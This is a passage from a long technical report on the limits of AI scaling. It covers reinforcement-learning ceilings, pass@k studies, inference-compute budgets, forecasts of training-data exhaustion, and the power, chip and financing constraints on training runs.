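| −10.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2% |
| −7.2 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 3% |
| −3.6 | 22.9 | 21.3 | 7% |
| 0 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 13% |
| 3.6 | 91 | 71 | 22% |
| 7.2 | 183 | 116 | 36% |
| 10.8 | 366 | 171 | 53% |
| 14.4 | 731 | 223 | 70% |

An analyst today would have only the top four rows of the S-curve and wouldn't know the original doubling time. An exponential that doubles every 3.8 months matches all four values to within 1.5%. The interval for Opus 4.6 extended from less than half of its estimated horizon to more than five times that estimate, so no realistic measurement of these four models could reveal the ceiling.

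If each measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a single model would fall clearly below the original exponential only after the S-curve had passed half its ceiling, with less than one doubling left. Measuring more models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Errors that affect all models equally don't change the slope, but an error in the rated times of the longest tasks mainly affects the newest models, where a slowdown would appear.

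METR's real data have the same problem. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to the revised horizons and found that all of them matched about equally well. They had similar scores for predicting data left out of the fit, and their success probabilities were similarly accurate, but their forecasts were very different. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a curve's forecast, whether that forecast is continued exponential growth or a ceiling.

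The logistic curve levels off gradually, so analysts have some chance of noticing the slowdown. Earlier data would show no sign of a sharp break, just as with a break in a scaling law.

In this example, the next doubling wouldn't show which curve is right, because after 3.6 months the two curves predict 91 and 71 hours. After almost eleven months they predict 366 and 171 hours, a difference that a good measurement could detect. For that, METR would need a large set of tasks that take people between four and nine working weeks each, with reliable measurements of how long people take on each one.

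## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning reach limits of their own?

Between early 2024 and late 2025, OpenAI's models rose quickly on capability indices while the loss of their base models hardly changed. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), lists scores that Anthropic published on AECI, its internal version of the ECI. The table shows them beside the losses.

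| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Epoch AI's public ECI shows a similar gap between GPT-4o and o1, so the pattern isn't unique to Anthropic's index.

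Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. But o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, also write out long reasoning before they answer. The 22 points therefore combine the effects of more training and more inference compute, which could reach their limits at different times.

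Ivanov estimated how much of open models' progress happens outside pretraining. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured their base models' loss on text newer than their training data. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved over the same period, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate changed little whether he measured loss on code or on web text.

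If this held for the leading companies, halting pretraining would slow progress by about half, provided that everything else kept improving at the same rate. Ivanov is unsure whether it would. Besides reinforcement learning, the 6.9 points include anything else that improves a model without lowering its base loss, such as training on a stronger model's answers.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable.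 If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs a supply of problems that the model solves only sometimes, and must add harder ones as the model improves.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that relates this kind of training to its results. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by a single AI chip. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. The team kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and recorded the average share of correct attempts on them every 100 steps. They call this share the pass rate, R, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

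R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A and B are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the Chinchilla formula.

The table applies the formula to two invented recipes that both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and reaches half of its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 61% and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain.

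| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 55% |
| 64,000 | 52% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 52% | 61% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the one that is worse in the long run. Quadrupling that recipe's compute from 16,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours would add less than two points, so reinforcement learning would seem to have reached its limit. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which methods that looked better at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones.

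They tested the curve's forecasts on two long runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and continued to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the forecast. This is good evidence that training with a stable recipe is predictable, but the extrapolations cover factors of only 2 and 2.8, while the Marin project forecast pretraining loss over a factor of about 300.

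### Why the ceiling belongs to the recipe

One of the largest changes in the ceiling came from reducing a rounding error. In the team's set-up, some chips write the attempts while others update the model, and the two groups use different software, so the same model gives slightly different token probabilities on each. The training method depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small mismatches do a lot of harm. When the team calculated the network's last layer at higher precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The lower ceiling was therefore the result of a numerical fault rather than a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

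The formula for updating the model and the number of attempts in each step also changed the ceiling. Other choices mostly changed how fast the model reached it. For example, keeping the chips from waiting for one another saved a lot of compute but left the ceiling about the same.

The pretrained model matters even more. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model in these experiments overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A ceiling fitted to one base model is therefore little help in predicting the next model's ceiling, and better pretraining can raise the limit of reinforcement learning. Errors in the answer key would also lower the ceiling.

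It is also uncertain whether a given set of results contains evidence of a ceiling at all. An S-shaped formula always produces one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R = R₀ + k × log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute and k is the gain per unit of the logarithm. Both formulas fitted the results with an average R² above 0.99, because the levelling-off usually comes at more compute than most researchers can afford. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, where the training results were noisier.

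The second invented recipe shows why doubling the GPU-hours isn't enough to choose between the formulas. Its pass rates are 30.3%, 40.5% and 50.8% at 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate rises by the same amount each time the hours triple, so the formula without a ceiling fits exactly. At 18,000 hours, that formula forecasts 57.2% and the S-curve forecasts 55.1%, a difference that noise could hide. The forecasts don't move far apart until 81,000 hours, when they are 71% and 60%. The formula without a ceiling must fail eventually, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, but its good fit means that the data often barely constrain the height of the ceiling.

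### Does it cost too much?

Reinforcement learning could also become unaffordable well before it stops improving models. Toby Ord argues this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rose along a roughly straight line in both charts, but the line for reinforcement learning was only about half as steep. An improvement that took 100 times the inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

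Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times the pretraining compute, which was roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. By this reasoning, a similar improvement from reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times the compute.

He attributes the inefficiency to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. That result carries at most one bit of information, and about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts.

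On this view, early gains took little compute because developers started from almost no reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. From DeepSeek's starting point, a developer could increase reinforcement learning compute 27-fold and only about double the project's total compute. A second 27-fold increase would then multiply the total by about 14.

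That arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it means developers can't repeat the growth of 2024 and 2025 many times. The estimate of a million is much weaker because it rests on one company's charts for one recipe and one competition. The later experiments show that the recipe and the size of the base model both change how much compute a given gain takes. Counting bits also treats every bit as equally valuable. Much of what a model learns from another page of web text concerns the writer's choice of words, while a single bit about whether a long proof worked may be far more useful for solving problems.

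OpenAI's progress gives Ord's critics some support. In nostalgebraist's breakdown by company, OpenAI's pace stayed about constant after its speed-up in 2024. If returns from reinforcement learning had run out quickly, it should have dropped again. The evidence for 2026 is less clear, because OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve that year and could have made up for weaker returns.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

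Reinforcement learning would have a more basic limit if it could only make a model more reliable at things its base model can already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60 of those 80 problems but can no longer solve the other 20 of those 80.

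| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 8 | 46% | 60% |
| 16 | 65% | 60% |
| 64 | 80% | 60% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were far more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the base models could solve more problems when given enough attempts. They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time helped models find solutions in fewer attempts when the base model could already find them, but often reduced the range of problems the models could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand that range.

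Some of the base models' success could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so luck can't explain everything. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems, even with many attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on that model's accuracy.

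Other researchers looked for tasks on which the base model fails completely. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual, on a mixture of mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model never solved, even with the largest number of attempts tested. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. Longer training did little to extend the range of problems the model could solve in areas where it was already strong, such as some mathematics tests.

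Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. They taught the model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. Afterwards, the model also did better on longer combinations it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

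These results rule out the strong claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. They conflict less than they seem to with the findings of Yue and colleagues, because most of the models in that study had trained for a shorter time on familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where the base model already knew the methods. A "new" ability is also hard to define. If a base model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly record no successes, and training that raises the rate to 50% will seem to have created the ability.

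Reinforcement learning depends on some initial success, because a model that fails every attempt has nothing to reinforce. Practice on easier problems can help by making a few attempts at harder ones succeed. The base model therefore determines where training can start, but how far it goes depends largely on the range of problems. Even if reinforcement learning only improved reliability, that would matter a great deal for long tasks, in which a single mistake can spoil the result.

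### More attempts and longer answers

The same formula for k attempts describes the simplest way to use inference compute, running the model many times and keeping the best result. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues did this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. They found that the share of problems solved kept growing over four orders of magnitude, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in attempts (quoted in METR's July 2026 review of ways to measure ability).

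A mixture of easy and hard problems can produce this steady growth. Suppose a test has three equally large groups of problems, which a model solves on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of its attempts. It solves about 25% of the test within 10 attempts, 58% within 100 and 88% within 1,000, because each tenfold increase lets it solve most of another group. If half of the problems were impossible for the model, the curve would level off at 50%, but nobody could see that from the first part of the curve.

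Something still has to pick out the right attempt from the wrong ones, which automated tests can do in programming. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts is right. But as the number of attempts grows, majority voting becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer.

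An imperfect checker also sets a limit. Suppose a model is right on 0.1% of its attempts and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right, however many attempts the model makes. The same checker would also harm reinforcement learning, because most of the attempts it rewarded would be wrong. Both methods therefore work best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check reliably, and a plateau in other fields may reflect poor checking rather than a limit on the models.

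The average cost of solving a problem through repeated attempts is the price of one attempt divided by the chance of success, a measure cited in METR's review. At $1 per attempt, a problem the model solves 2% of the time costs $50 on average, and one it solves once in 10,000 attempts costs $10,000. Returns shrink as the number of attempts grows. Another paper in the review reports that the solve rate of AlphaCode, an early programming system from DeepMind, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts, but took a million to pass 30%.

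A model can also spend the compute on one longer answer, checking and correcting its work, but this doesn't always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models simple tasks with misleading details. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, and the model must count the fruits while ignoring a stated probability that the apple is of a certain variety. As some Claude models reasoned longer, they used the irrelevant numbers in their answers more often. OpenAI's o-series models were less distracted by such details but tended to treat a question that resembled a famous problem as if it were that problem.

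The team chose these tasks to bring out failures, and the models are now more than a year old, so the results don't imply that longer reasoning hurts in general. They do show that a model's score can fall because of how it uses extra tokens. Researchers testing for this effect have to compare long and short attempts at the same question, since models usually reason longer about harder questions and would get more of those wrong anyway.

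### Where to stop the test

Because scores depend on spending, an evaluator who stops too early can make them appear to plateau. METR recommends reporting a score at a fixed budget only when more spending would hardly change it. If the score is still rising, the choice of budget partly determines which model looks better and how fast models seem to improve. METR cites a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute limited the models it tested to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon.

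Two studies from 2026 that METR quotes describe how these curves change from one generation of models to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues) found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens for the same result. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues) found both kinds of improvement, with newer models progressing faster with their first tokens and some continuing to make progress where others had stopped. A newer model may therefore keep gaining from extra tokens past the point where its predecessor stopped, and a comparison at a small token budget can miss most of the improvement.

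Evaluators can also distort the curve by recording a model's progress at intervals during one long run. This uses less compute than starting a separate run for each budget, but a model given a week may plan differently from one given a day, so its results after the first day may underestimate what it could do with a one-day limit. The early part of the curve would then be too low, and the later gains from extra compute would look too large.

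Differences in how well models use long answers may also explain a puzzle in the 2026 data. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster early that year, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, changed trend at the same time. METR's researchers had reason to expect a change, since they think a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026 in *Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies*. Techkoll reports that they think progress in using extra output can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes, and that the contribution of each factor to the performance of OpenAI's models has varied over time. Both indices measure the combined effect of the two factors, because models can write as much as they need.

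An index could rise steadily even if one source of progress had reached a plateau. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better base models added 2 points to the index in 2025 and better use of long answers added 14, while in 2026 they added 10 and 6. The index would rise by 16 points in both years, even though the gains from base models grew fivefold and the gains from long answers fell by more than half.

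The explanation requires progress from reasoning to have slowed at about the time progress from pretraining sped up. That timing would be less of a coincidence if a company had moved people and compute from reasoning to pretraining, but METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its research reports. Evaluators could test it by giving all of OpenAI's models the same tasks with limits of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 output tokens. If the explanation is right, successive models from the years of flat loss should differ mostly in how much they gain from the higher limits, while those from 2026 should have improved most at the lowest limit.

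## How soon could data, compute or money stop further scaling?

Researchers estimate when a shortage of text, chips, electric power or money could stop further scaling by projecting developers' demand for that input and its supply each year, then finding the year when demand overtakes supply. Every figure is uncertain, so they give each one a range, draw values from those ranges many times, calculate a date for each draw and use the spread of dates as the forecast.

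A simplified calculation shows how the stock of text and the growth of training sets affect when text could run out. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If developers double that amount every year, they will reach 300 trillion tokens after 4.3 years, in 2028. They would reach 100 trillion after 2.7 years and 1,000 trillion after 6.1, so a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only 3.3 years. If training sets instead grow by 50% a year, they will reach 300 trillion after 7.4 years.

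### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when training data will run out. The team assumed that developers wanted high-quality text, meaning books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and selected web pages, and estimated that about 9 trillion words of it existed (range 4.6 to 17 trillion). The largest training sets already held 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year. The team's summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives 2024 as the median date for using up the high-quality text. For lower-quality text it gives 2032 or 2040, depending on how the team projected demand. Even so, the team saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

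Two years later, the median date had moved to 2028. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a revision also called *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose because of two findings by other researchers about how existing text could be used, not because people were writing more. Well-filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Models could also usefully be trained on the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

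The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, and the run that uses up the text would then take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, the date moves to 2027. With 100 times as many, it would have been 2025. A developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could also keep enlarging the model, which by the Chinchilla formula would bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before the loss levelled off.

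Including private posts and messages could raise the stock of text to about 3 quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they regard training on such text as a grave violation of privacy.

By 2026 the first forecast had clearly failed. ForkLog reported in April that DeepSeek had trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. That is roughly 26 trillion words, well above the top of the 2022 range for all high-quality text, although DeepSeek's training data may include languages and sources that the estimate left out. The revised forecast is harder to check because the leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets, which may be much larger than DeepSeek's. Growth from 15 to 32 trillion tokens in two years is about 46% a year, and at that pace 300 trillion tokens would last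 until about 2032.

### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how well repeated text substitutes for new text. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some on the same text hundreds of times. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times, and an identical model on 178 billion tokens without repetition. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

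To describe the whole range, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with the effective number of tokens, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R*, a fitted constant of about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The table applies the formula to a collection of one trillion tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with new text |
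|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 8% |
| 100 | 100 trillion | 16.0 trillion | 0.1% |

However many times the model trains on the collection, it gains no more than it would from 16 trillion new tokens, so further passes eventually stop lowering the loss.

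Muennighoff and colleagues' formula assumes that extra passes over the data can't do harm, but a model trained on the same text too many times memorises it and gets worse on other text. They saw this in some runs, including one with 44 passes, and the formula predicted a much lower loss than those runs reached.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for training methods that avoid this problem. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. With the usual training method, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. With weight decay at up to 30 times the usual strength, larger networks once again outperformed smaller ones. From a fitted curve, the researchers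 estimated that an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43.

They got below that floor by training several smaller networks separately and averaging their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each were enough. They estimated that many large networks could together match the best loss of the usual recipe with about a fifth of the text. Running many networks for every answer would take a lot of computation, but a single small network trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

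If training sets double every year, a fivefold saving postpones a shortage by a little over two years. But the floors are extrapolations from a few points, and 200 million tokens is 1/75,000 of the text Llama 3 used. Kim and colleagues tested larger collections and expect the saving to persist, but nobody has shown it at the scale of a leading model. Text diffusion may offer another saving, since *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models learn more from repeated text than standard models.

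Developers usually repeat their best text most often, so they can run short of good text long before they have used all the available text. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two data mixtures on models with 850 million parameters, one repeating the best 5% of documents about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two runs had similar losses early on, but the more repetitive one later improved more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

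Their formula treats training as collecting information from documents. In its simplest form, a model trained on a document T times collects a share 1 − e^(−λT) of the document's information, where λ depends on the size of the model. If λ is 0.2, one pass collects 18% of the information, four collect 55% and sixteen collect 96%. Better documents contain more information. After fitting the full formula to 27 training runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues forecast the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 0.15% on average.

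An ordinary scaling law fitted to small models predicted better performance than larger models achieved, so a shortage of good text can look like a failure of scaling.

### Training on text that models write

Models can write far more text than people do, but that text is useful only if the next model learns something from it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues described the evidence on this as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing, although adding human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data had worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where software can reject wrong answers.

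Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates how much compute it would take to generate training data with a model. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. Letting the current model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer and, by an earlier Epoch AI estimate, raises the quality to that of a model with ten times the training compute. Writing the whole training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. The developer would therefore need about twice the compute in total, which is half a year's growth if compute quadruples annually. In that case, a shortage of text would modestly increase the demand for chips. The calculation is speculative because it assumes that better answers are as useful for training as new human text, and Epoch AI knew of no large pretraining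 run that had tested this.

### Power, chips and time

The same study estimates the largest training run that each of several inputs would allow by 2030. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when the study appeared.

| Input | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
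| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for successive steps | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row concerns latency. A network's layers have to run in sequence, and the program has to finish one batch of text before starting the next. Each step takes microseconds no matter how many chips are used, so a run of fixed length can complete only a limited number of steps.

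Epoch AI's estimate of power needs starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs should together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts, of which one company might use 8 gigawatts for a single run. That would be just about enough, and Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

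Construction has since matched or outpaced this forecast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also reports that by mid-2026 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and drew 1.1 gigawatts. That is already within the range the study gave for 2030.

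If all those chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI at that time, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So a lack of chips in one place can't be why nobody has announced a run several times larger. Developers may be using the chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, or they may be keeping larger runs secret.

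The supply of chips may still slow growth within a few years. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and it can't yet tell whether growth is slowing further. The current rate is within the range assumed in the 2024 study, where 30% to 100% more chips each year and 44% more speed per chip give total growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. But the compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer or using a larger share of the world's chips, but neither can continue indefinitely. A company that started with 10% of the world's chips and doubled its share every year would need all of them after 3.3 years.

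The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* expects compute growth to slow by a factor of three or four after 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts a slowdown, because very large data centres usually take years to build. It expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later list of sites has Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, so lead times may be shorter than they looked.

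### Better methods move the limit

Each of these forecasts depends on how much of an input a given improvement requires, and better methods keep changing that amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han measured how much the requirements had fallen. They took a typical public training recipe and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with many combinations of the two. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than their losses.

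At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training on the text of 2025 took a twelfth of the compute needed to reach the same scores with the text of 2019. Better network designs and training settings reduced the required compute by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of progress were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, or nearly half every year.

Patel and Han doubt that the comparison holds for large models, which use tens of millions of times as much compute. A small network gains a lot from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one has room for almost anything useful. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that the large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Better designs may matter more at large scale than a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can show, because many of them keep runs as large as 10²⁶ FLOP from becoming unstable or running out of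 memory.

Efficiency gains can depend on scale even when both methods follow unbroken power laws. Suppose, with invented exponents, that with C units of compute an old method has an excess loss of C^−0.10 and a new one has C^−0.12. The old method needs C^1.2 units to match the new one, so the new one needs less compute by a factor of C^0.2. That factor is about 2.5 when C is 100 and 16 when C is a million.

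Researchers disagree about how often algorithmic gains grow with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested formulas in which the exponents improve over time and concluded that the effect was negligible. By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and others, finds that developers at the frontier of compute have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those with small models have gained much less, at rates closer to that of hardware progress. Two of the largest gains, from replacing older networks with transformers and Kaplan's advice with Chinchilla's, grow with scale.

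If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a chip shortage would slow progress more than the forecasts imply, because it would limit both larger runs and the efficiency gains that only large runs can reveal or use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them. Observers might then wrongly conclude that researchers had run out of ideas.

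### When would the money stop?

The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, since spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash by 23%. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter, close to that forecast.

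Companies can keep building after their spending passes their operating cash. They are still very profitable, and they are raising money through debt, new shares and leases, according to FactSet (2026). But if both trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash by 38% one year after that point and by 91% after two. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on whether lenders and shareholders expect a return. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

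Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose a developer could bring in $5 billion from a $1 billion run, $8 billion from a $3.5 billion run or $14 billion from a $12.25 billion run. The largest run would make a profit of $1.75 billion, compared with $4.5 billion for the middle one. The developer would therefore do better to stop scaling at $3.5 billion, even though the largest run would produce the best model and its training loss would match the forecast.

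A limit set by returns would therefore be invisible in the loss curve. Prices would help to distinguish it from a shortage:

| What stops further scaling | Loss compared with the scaling law | Price of renting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Too little new text | Higher than forecast, as developers repeat old text | No clear change |
| Too few chips or too little power | As forecast | Rises |
| Returns too low | As forecast | Falls, as developers cancel orders |

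So far, the evidence points to scarce chips more than weak returns as the limit on scaling. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than supply capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold each year. But strong demand can also hold back training, because chips that serve customers earn money immediately. If developers moved chips from training to serving customers, their largest training runs would stop growing even while chip prices and revenue were high.

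## Which limits can be proved to hold at any scale?

A mathematical proof can rule something out for models of every size if its assumptions hold, whereas shortages of text, chips and money can ease when prices or methods change. The proofs about language models concern the unpredictability of text, the calculations a transformer can carry out and the errors it makes. In related work, theorists try to derive the scaling laws themselves.

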